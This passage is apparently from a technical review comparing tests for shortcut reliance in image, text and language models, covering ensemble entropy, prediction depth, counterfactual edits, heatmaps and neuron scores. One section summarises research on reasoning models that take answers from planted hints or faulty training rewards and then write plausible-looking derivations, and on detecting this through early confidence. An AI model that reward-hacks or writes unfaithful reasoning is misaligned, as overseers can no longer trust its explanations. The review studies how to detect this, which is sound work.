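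Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, found images that seem to fit that last case. They trained a group of ResNets on CIFAR-10, calculated the ensemble entropy for each test image after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and averaged it over training. They then looked at the misclassified images with the lowest average entropy, where the networks had consistently agreed on a class other than the label.

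Some of these images had the wrong label, such as cars labelled as trucks. In others, the networks seemed to follow a spurious feature. They classified planes over the sea as ships, and birds with open wings against a blue sky as planes. Images with high values more often had features common to several classes, such as a white background, and lacked a clear view of the object. Şimşek and colleagues identified these features by looking at the images. They did not replace the backgrounds, so the sea is a plausible but untested cause of the "ship" predictions.

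*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example to show how such confident errors arise. Each input has two numbers, and only the sign of the first determines the class. In the training data, the second number usually rises and falls with the first, so a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin gives weight to both. If its score is their sum, an input of −1 and 3 scores 2, well on the positive side, although its correct class is negative. Other classifiers trained on the same data would probably weight the two numbers similarly, so averaging their predictions would not remove the error, and disagreement between them would not reveal it.

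Different starting weights don't guarantee different predictions either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members of an ensemble of graph neural networks, which process data made of connected nodes, ended up with different weights but nearly the same function. They still agreed when a shift in the inputs increased their errors. The paper contrasts them with more familiar kinds of deep network, where ensemble members differ more. It did not study shortcuts, but it shows that agreement between independently trained networks can be weak evidence that they are right.

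Disagreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Severe blurring raised disagreement among three networks by about 31%, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. A shortcut test that uses disagreement therefore needs a matched neutral input as a control, just as one that uses entropy does.

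### Ensemble entropy and prediction depth

*Beyond Distribution Shift* reports that, for ensembles of linear models, mean entropy on KMNIST fell from 1.04 to 0.107 when the images included a white patch whose position revealed the class. Mean entropy on MNIST was 0.491, so the patch made the characters seem much easier to classify than ordinary digits, which is a reason to suspect a shortcut.

The researchers describe this value as an expectation over the models' softmax entropy, so it appears to be the mean entropy of the individual models, not the entropy of their averaged prediction. If so, a fall to 0.107 shows that the individual models became more certain, but not whether they agreed.

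Their main measure was prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. It estimates the layer at which a network's prediction settles. After each layer, one compares the image's internal representation with those of the training images, finds the 30 nearest, and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it at every later layer. If the votes after layers 1 to 5 are 8, 3, 8, 3 and 3, and the network predicts 3, the depth is 4.

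On KMNIST, low prediction depth went with heavy reliance on the white patch. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. A network trained with the patches classified only about 8% of the characters correctly after the patches were removed, compared with about 98% for a network trained without them.

Prediction depth is also related to disagreement. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 ResNet-18s on each of several datasets. For each image, they measured prediction depth in one network and the share of the other 24 that predicted the most common class. The other networks tended to agree more on images with low depth in the first. In an experiment with 250 networks, low depth was associated with agreement whether or not the most common prediction was correct.

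An easy shortcut should therefore make ensemble members agree on images that contain it. This is compatible with the disagreement Wimmer and colleagues found, because their test images lacked the shortcut. It also means that interpreting disagreement requires knowing whether the image contains the shortcut.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* compared entropy and prediction depth on the task of detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is a spurious feature because it is a sign of treatment. A DenseNet-121 convolutional network had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both cases. Many predictions settled in surprisingly early layers, and heatmaps for those layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects.

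For the entropy method, the researchers used an ensemble of much smaller networks, each with a single convolutional layer. With it, they found some simple artefacts in the X-rays but not the drains. They then trained the same small architecture to detect drains directly, on a different set of X-rays, and it reached an AUC of only 0.58 (guessing gives 0.5). The small networks could hardly detect drains, so their entropy could not be expected to reveal reliance on them. The comparison shows that the ensemble should consist of networks like the one being tested, but not that prediction depth is better than entropy. An ensemble of DenseNets would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers note that training one takes much more computation.

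They also used prediction depth to argue against monitoring accuracy alone. On the chest X-rays, the suspicious early predictions were visible after the first epoch and remained throughout training, while the accuracy and AUC curves showed no sign of a problem.

Their experiment with easy and hard spurious features, mentioned in the comparison of training methods, shows the problem especially clearly when validation accuracy is included. Each image consisted of two stacked pictures. The bottom one, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the top one was a spurious feature that matched the class perfectly. The table shows mean accuracy over four runs, in percent.

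| Top picture | Validation accuracy | Accuracy with top picture blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.95 | 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 99.12 | 98.95 |

The networks with higher validation accuracy had learned almost nothing useful about the clothes, so choosing between the two groups by validation accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one.

Low prediction depth shows that a feature is easy, but not that it is spurious. Baldock and colleagues found that clear, typical images also have low depth. Early predictions are suspicious for pneumothorax because even radiologists find it hard to detect. They would be weaker evidence of a shortcut in classifying handwritten digits, whose shapes are fairly easy to classify.

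### What to report for an ensemble

The table extends the three-network example to ensembles of five, each tested on lone patches in all ten colours. As before, *b* is the amount that a patch adds to the logit of its shortcut class. In the last column, no member uses the patch. Each member instead favours a different class, perhaps because of the dark canvas, giving it a probability of 0.94 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine.

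| | All *b* = 5 | All *b* = 2 | Two with *b* = 5, three with *b* = 0 | Five different favourite classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean member entropy (nats) | 0.34 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble entropy (nats) | 0.34 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Disagreement (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| Agreement rate of averaged prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Mean agreement rate of members | 100% | 100% | 46% | 10% |

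(The 10% for members that ignore the patch assumes that software breaks ties in favour of the same class each time.)

Ensemble entropy is similar in the last three columns, at 1.75 to 1.92 nats, although the members rely on the patch to very different degrees. All five use it moderately in the second column, two use it heavily in the third, and none uses it in the fourth. Mean member entropy can't be used to distinguish the first column from the last, because it is the same in both.

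A report on an ensemble should therefore give the mean member entropy, the ensemble entropy and the agreement rate, along with the same measures for matched neutral inputs. Disagreement is the difference between the two entropies. The report should give the agreement rate for each member as well as for the averaged prediction, because averaging can hide members that ignore the patch, as in the third column. Hidayat's background-follow rate has this limitation because it is calculated only after averaging. With only five members, the report can easily list each one's entropy, which would show that the mean of 1.52 comes from two values of 0.34 and three of 2.30.

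If people will use the ensemble as a single classifier, the values for its averaged prediction matter most, because that prediction determines the errors they encounter. The members' own values are more relevant for testing whether a training method produces networks that rely on the shortcut, and each member then counts as one trained network. Comparing the ensembles that two methods produce requires several ensembles per method, because averaging five networks gives only one ensemble result.

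## How other tests for shortcut reliance compare

The spurious-only test measures how a network responds to the spurious feature, a patch, when no digit is present. In ordinary images, the patch may affect the network's output only in combination with the digit. Tests that keep the core feature can detect such combinations. Some other methods examine the inside of the network, and some search for features that nobody has suspected yet, which the spurious-only test can't do.

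### Changing the shortcut and keeping the rest

A counterfactual edit changes only the spurious feature in an image, so any change in the classifier's output must come from that feature. Drawing a different patch beside a digit is easy, but removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray is much harder because something plausible has to take its place. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) presents FastDiME, a method for making such edits.

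FastDiME uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it. At each denoising step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. A mask restores the original pixels wherever the edited image hardly differs from the original. An earlier method, DiME, ran a full inner denoising process at every step to give the classifier a clean image. FastDiME estimates the clean image directly, which cut the time for five face photographs from 219 seconds to 14.

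To check that the edits measure reliance, Weng and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on three versions of each of four datasets. The shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of positive images, and the 50% version was balanced. They then edited every image in a balanced test set, removing the shortcut where it was present and adding it where it was absent. The table shows the mean absolute change in what they call confidence, which seems to be the probability of the positive class rather than the largest probability.

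| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| NIH | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ISIC | Malignant lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in all four datasets. But it doesn't fall to zero at 50%, where the shortcut was of little use to the networks. Absolute changes can't cancel out, so every side effect of the edit raises the average. On ISIC, the values for 75% and 50% are almost the same.

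Signed changes are more informative. For the CheXpert network trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. At 50%, both averages were within 0.02 of zero. On CelebA at 50%, the probability fell by 0.09 when the edit removed a smile and by 0.04 when it added one. A network that used smiles should respond to these two edits in opposite directions. If adding and removing a smile have equal and opposite effects, the editing itself lowers the probability by about 0.065, and the smile changes it by only 0.025.

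Weng and colleagues also measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same quantity as the AUC for the bird feeder photographs. Here it measures how well a network's scores separate positive cases from negative ones. The CheXpert network trained at 100% had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the training correlation and 0.58 on balanced ones. Such a drop suggests that the network uses a shortcut but doesn't show which one. If patients with pacemakers also tend to have text markers on their X-rays, the network could be using either. Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness because it also compares different sets of images. An edit that removes only the pacemaker can distinguish between the two explanations, and it doesn't require a diagnosis for the test images.

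Edits keep the digit in the image, so they can also reveal interactions, such as the earlier example of a patch that affects the logits only beside a digit. For some features, an edit is the only option because the feature can't be shown alone, as with a smile, which needs a face.

The spurious-only test is more sensitive than editing the spurious feature when the core feature is very strong. Suppose a network sums the features' contributions to its logits, with the digit contributing 12 and the patch 5. Changing the patch then moves the probability of 3 by only about 0.001, whereas the entropy on a lone patch is 0.34 nats. Diagnosing an enlarged heart is hard enough that the networks trained on balanced data reached an AUROC of only about 0.73, so an edit could change their probabilities substantially. For easy tasks, comparing logits before and after the edit makes more sense.

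The main risk is that the edit changes more than the shortcut. An image generator can learn the same correlation as the classifier, so it might shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only diseased patients to train the classifier that guides the edits, and by limiting the edits with the mask. *RoentMod* (2025) describes having a person draw the mask so that the generator doesn't add other devices elsewhere in the X-ray. The BG-gap avoids generators by pasting objects onto existing backgrounds, but this requires a control for the cut edges.

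Counterfactual images can be used to measure shortcut reliance, and training on them can reduce it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports that, under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.593 for a classifier trained without counterfactual images and 0.115 for one trained with them. If the same generator produced the training and test images, part of this drop may only reflect the classifier's familiarity with that generator's edits.

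### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a prediction, and is usually computed from the gradient of a class score. It needs no edited images and can show where in an image the shortcut is, but it may not alert someone who doesn't already suspect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks whose shortcuts they had chosen.

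They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the patient's stage of development, they added a hospital tag to every training image from the pre-puberty class. Other networks learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the signal, they took images that it did not assign to the signal's class *j*, added the signal, and measured

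$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(\hat y(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all of them. The score is an agreement rate on edited images, so Adebayo and colleagues were judging explanations against a simpler test of the output.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for images that contain the tag.

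| Heatmap method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag for the spurious networks, but they also highlighted it for networks that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient heatmap was slightly closer to the ideal than the spurious network's. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Adding the tag and checking whether the prediction changes is a much clearer test, and it requires no more knowledge of the feature.

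A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on untagged hand X-rays and found similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which they rate as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer with only one network to inspect has no second heatmap to compare, and the difference does not identify a tag as the cause. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, all the heatmap methods struggled even on images that contained it.

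Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. When the researchers tested for each spurious signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, they could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked more images with the spurious signal near the top for spurious networks, provided that the input being explained contained the signal.

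*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* presents a case where ranking training images works without an input that contains the shortcut. A network trained on sheep and cows with a patch as the shortcut often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of one of these sheep could not show the missing patch, but tracing the error to influential training images and mapping the important pixels in them revealed it. This method depends on finding an error that the missing patch caused.

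Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants, only some of whom knew about the possible spurious signals, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without an explanation, those who did not know gave both the normal and the spurious network a median rating of 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, their median for the spurious network was 3, the middle of the scale. Explanations therefore seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the network. Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

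The study covers only image classifiers and a few explanation methods, so it doesn't rule out better methods. It shows that a method that runs without a named feature may still need one before anyone can interpret its results.

### Scores for individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measure how much each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to the spurious region. For neuron *i* and image *j*, they compute a heatmap with GradCAM and keep only its strongest region, a binary map $b_{ij}$. A second binary map, $m_j$, marks the spurious feature. The neuron spurious score is the average overlap over *N* images:

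$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

If the strongest region covers 40 pixels and 30 of them lie on the patch, that image contributes 0.75. The method needs the network's internal values and a mask of the spurious feature in each image, so it can't find a feature that nobody has marked.

Le and colleagues applied it to skin lesion classifiers. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. The worst group in the test set was images of malignant lesions to which the researchers had added a patch. In the table, last-layer retraining used data balanced across groups, and PruSC removes connections throughout the network.

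| Network | Worst-group accuracy | Mean neuron spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 71% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, PruSC | 73% | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 16% | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer retrained | 76% | 0.26 |

Retraining the last layer nearly doubled the ResNet's worst-group accuracy but left the score almost unchanged, because the neurons still responded to patches. Entropy on a patch shown alone could detect the effect of retraining. The score is also a poor way to compare reliance between architectures. The transformer had a lower score than the ResNet but did worse on malignant lesions with patches. Its neurons tended to respond to more scattered regions, which lowers the overlap without necessarily lowering the patch's effect on the prediction.

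The score also depends on the size of the spurious region. Under the formula, a neuron whose heatmap covered the whole image evenly would score 0.05 for a patch that fills 5% of the image and 0.7 for a background that fills 70% of it. This suggests caution when comparing scores for patches with scores for backgrounds.

Internal measures are more useful for finding where a network processes a shortcut and whether the shortcut can be removed without harming the network's other abilities. Le and colleagues switched off the ResNet neurons with scores above 0.7, which raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. In another experiment, they removed connections that seemed to encode patches. The network's accuracy became nearly the same with and without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, apparently because some of those connections also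 helped it recognise malignant lesions. Entropy on lone patches could have shown that the patch had lost its influence, but not that the network had become worse at recognising malignant lesions.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has suspected

Someone has to decide which feature is spurious before making a spurious-only input. FastDiME and the neuron spurious score also require this decision. Other methods search for candidate spurious features.

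*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of many images into clusters. A small, unusual cluster may come from a shortcut. SpRAy revealed that a classifier recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks. A person still has to judge the clusters, but doesn't need to have thought of watermarks beforehand. Prediction depth can also flag suspiciously easy images without anyone naming a feature first.

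Ordinary counterfactual explanations can also produce candidate shortcuts. They change an image until the classifier predicts another class, and a person then examines what changed. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that a good counterfactual should remain a realistic image and ideally change a single concept. The smallest change that flips a prediction is often faint noise, from which a person can learn little about shortcuts.

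Newer systems automate more of the search. *SpurLens* (2025) studies language models that also accept images. It uses an object detector to rank images by how clearly they show each candidate feature, then compares how well the model recognises the target object with and without that feature. The feature with the largest gap is the strongest candidate for a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such a gap shows correlation, not causal contribution, since images with and without the feature may differ in other ways.

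*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer. It looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it in unbiased data. On ImageNet, it found graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Earlier work had found both, and Neuhaus and colleagues had identified the bird feeders using principal components and human labelling. Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how many shortcuts the search misses.

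Researchers can use a candidate from any of these searches as the input to a spurious-only test, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders. Searching and testing work well together, especially if they use different images.

### Text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava introduced the agreement rate with UNMASK, a system that searches for surface patterns and tests them. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns as short rules that a computer can evaluate as true or false. One rule might check whether the hypothesis contains "never". UNMASK then uses statistical tests to keep the rules that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

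An association in the data alone does not show that a classifier uses the pattern. The remaining rules therefore go through the two checks described earlier, first on texts in which the pattern points to the wrong label and then on texts rewritten without it. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of finding this pattern were ten times as high in examples with its associated label as in other examples, but the final test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa used it.

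The rewriting check can detect a word that matters only in combination with the premise, which a hypothesis-only input would miss. However, the hypothesis-only input takes less work and avoids rewriting errors. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. Rewriting also sometimes removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one of them.

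On film reviews and similar texts, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 word patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "awesome" express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. It may also be simply because a meaning-preserving rewrite has to replace "awesome" with another positive expression, so the probability of "positive" can stay high even if the original word had a strong effect. Prediction entropy would probably be low if the input were only "awesome", but the classifier would be correctly using a core feature. Neither test is enough on its own to determine whether a classifier should use a feature.

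UNMASK can find only the shortcuts its rules can describe, which are words, text lengths and combinations of words. It would miss a vague difference in style or topic that no short rule describes.

### Language models that reason before answering

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use entropy differently in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, a study of language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model may take the answer from a hint in the question and then write a plausible derivation. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such a model would settle on its answer unusually early.

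After each step of the written reasoning, they stop the model, append markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, and record the probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*, the confidence at that point is the negative entropy

$$C = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A value near zero means the model assigns almost all its probability to one next token. The score is the area under the curve of *C* plotted against the share of the reasoning completed. A model that is certain from the beginning scores higher than one that becomes certain only at the end.

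The researchers produced shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they told the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions whose number in the list was the answer. In the third, they used a training reward that also accepted wrong answers if they were divisible by 5 in mathematics or contained a "2" in coding tasks. They labelled a response as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or faulty reward but failed without it.

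AUROC here is the chance that a random shortcut response gets a higher score than a random faithful one. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it was 0.784 with the professor's hint and 0.874 with the hidden numbering. With the faulty reward, the paper gives 0.904 in one table and 0.928 in another. The values for coding were lower, from 0.637 to 0.774, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer answers. A distribution over one token can be concentrated because all likely answers begin the same way, even if the rest of the answer is still uncertain.

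They also tried measuring confidence by the probability of the correct answer. This worked well when the shortcut led to the correct answer, but its AUROC was 0.100 for mathematics with the faulty reward, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives the highest probability. With coloured patches, this was a weakness, since entropy alone could not distinguish a network that followed the patches from one that always predicted 7.

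These entropies are not comparable with those of a digit classifier. The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for a classifier with ten digits and 11.5 nats for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most of which are never plausible answers. The question also stays in the prompt throughout. If only the professor's hint were left, repeating the hinted answer would be reasonable, so it would be weak evidence of shortcut reliance.

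Early confidence is also not enough to show that a model used a shortcut. A model may reach the correct answer to an easy question immediately, just as a network may classify a clear digit in an early layer. Zhang and colleagues used only challenging questions for the mathematics tasks, which makes an early answer more suspicious. On everyday questions, the same score would probably produce more false alarms.

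### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, use counterfactual edits to test language models on physics. They wrote 155 families of four problems. The problems in a family differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, which is checked with a computer algebra system. In one family, an object of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s, and the floor of the laboratory measures 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct kinetic energy of 36 joules each time, so accuracy could not have revealed any effect of the floor's size. But the model's probability for that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the smallest and the largest floor, a drop of 1.03 in log probability.

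For each family, Mishra and colleagues took the largest fall in log-probability relative to the first problem, and called the model sensitive if the fall was at least 0.5. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32. The largest falls tended to occur when an irrelevant number was close to the answer. For example, log-probability fell by 10.03 when the irrelevant number was a torque of 6.9 N·m and the correct answer was 6.928 N·m.

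The study then tested two ways to predict, before Qwen wrote an answer, which families it would be sensitive to. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the values in a hidden layer. The other used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, passed through a classifier trained on the same labels. The AUROC, which is the chance that a sensitive family gets a higher score than a stable one, was 0.760 for the probe and 0.727 for entropy on 135 families. The difference of 0.033 was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141).

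The interval allows for a sizeable advantage for the probe or a smaller one for entropy, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good. The researchers also chose the probe's layer as the best of 28, which may slightly overstate its performance. Still, if a signal from the output does about as well, it is hard to justify reading hidden layers on this evidence alone. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any such probe with a fitted entropy baseline.

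The result is less informative about whether entropy measures shortcut reliance. Sensitive problems were often difficult, and a probe trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly reached 0.766, so entropy may partly have detected difficulty. High entropy could therefore predict sensitivity here, whereas in the digit example the sign of a shortcut is low entropy on a lone patch. Measuring sensitivity directly, by comparing the four problems in a family, is much closer to FastDiME than to a spurious-only test.

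### Access, knowledge and sources of error

The table compares the tests by what each one requires and by the error most likely to affect its result. Several also need data for training or comparison.

| Test | Access to the model | Knowledge of the feature | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-only entropy | Output probabilities | Named and separable from the core feature | Unfamiliar inputs, or a patch that works only beside a digit |
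| Worst-group accuracy | Predicted classes | Named, with a label for each image | Other differences between the groups |
| Counterfactual image edits (FastDiME) | Output probabilities | Named, with labels to train the image editor | Edits that change more than the shortcut |
| Heatmaps | Usually gradients | Not needed to make one, but often needed to interpret it | Highlighting a feature that the network ignores |
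| TCAV | Hidden layers and gradients | Defined as a concept by the user | Failing to test the right concept |
| Neuron spurious score | Hidden layers and gradients | Named, with a mask in each image | Neurons that respond to a feature without affecting the output |
| Prediction depth | Hidden layers | None | Mistaking an easy core feature for a shortcut |
| UNMASK | Output probabilities | None, if a short rule can describe it | Rewrites that remove several features |
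| Early answer commitment | Next-token probabilities at each step | None | Easy questions and long answers |
| Fitted entropy for physics problems | Next-token probabilities | Examples already labelled as sensitive or stable | Mistaking difficulty for sensitivity |
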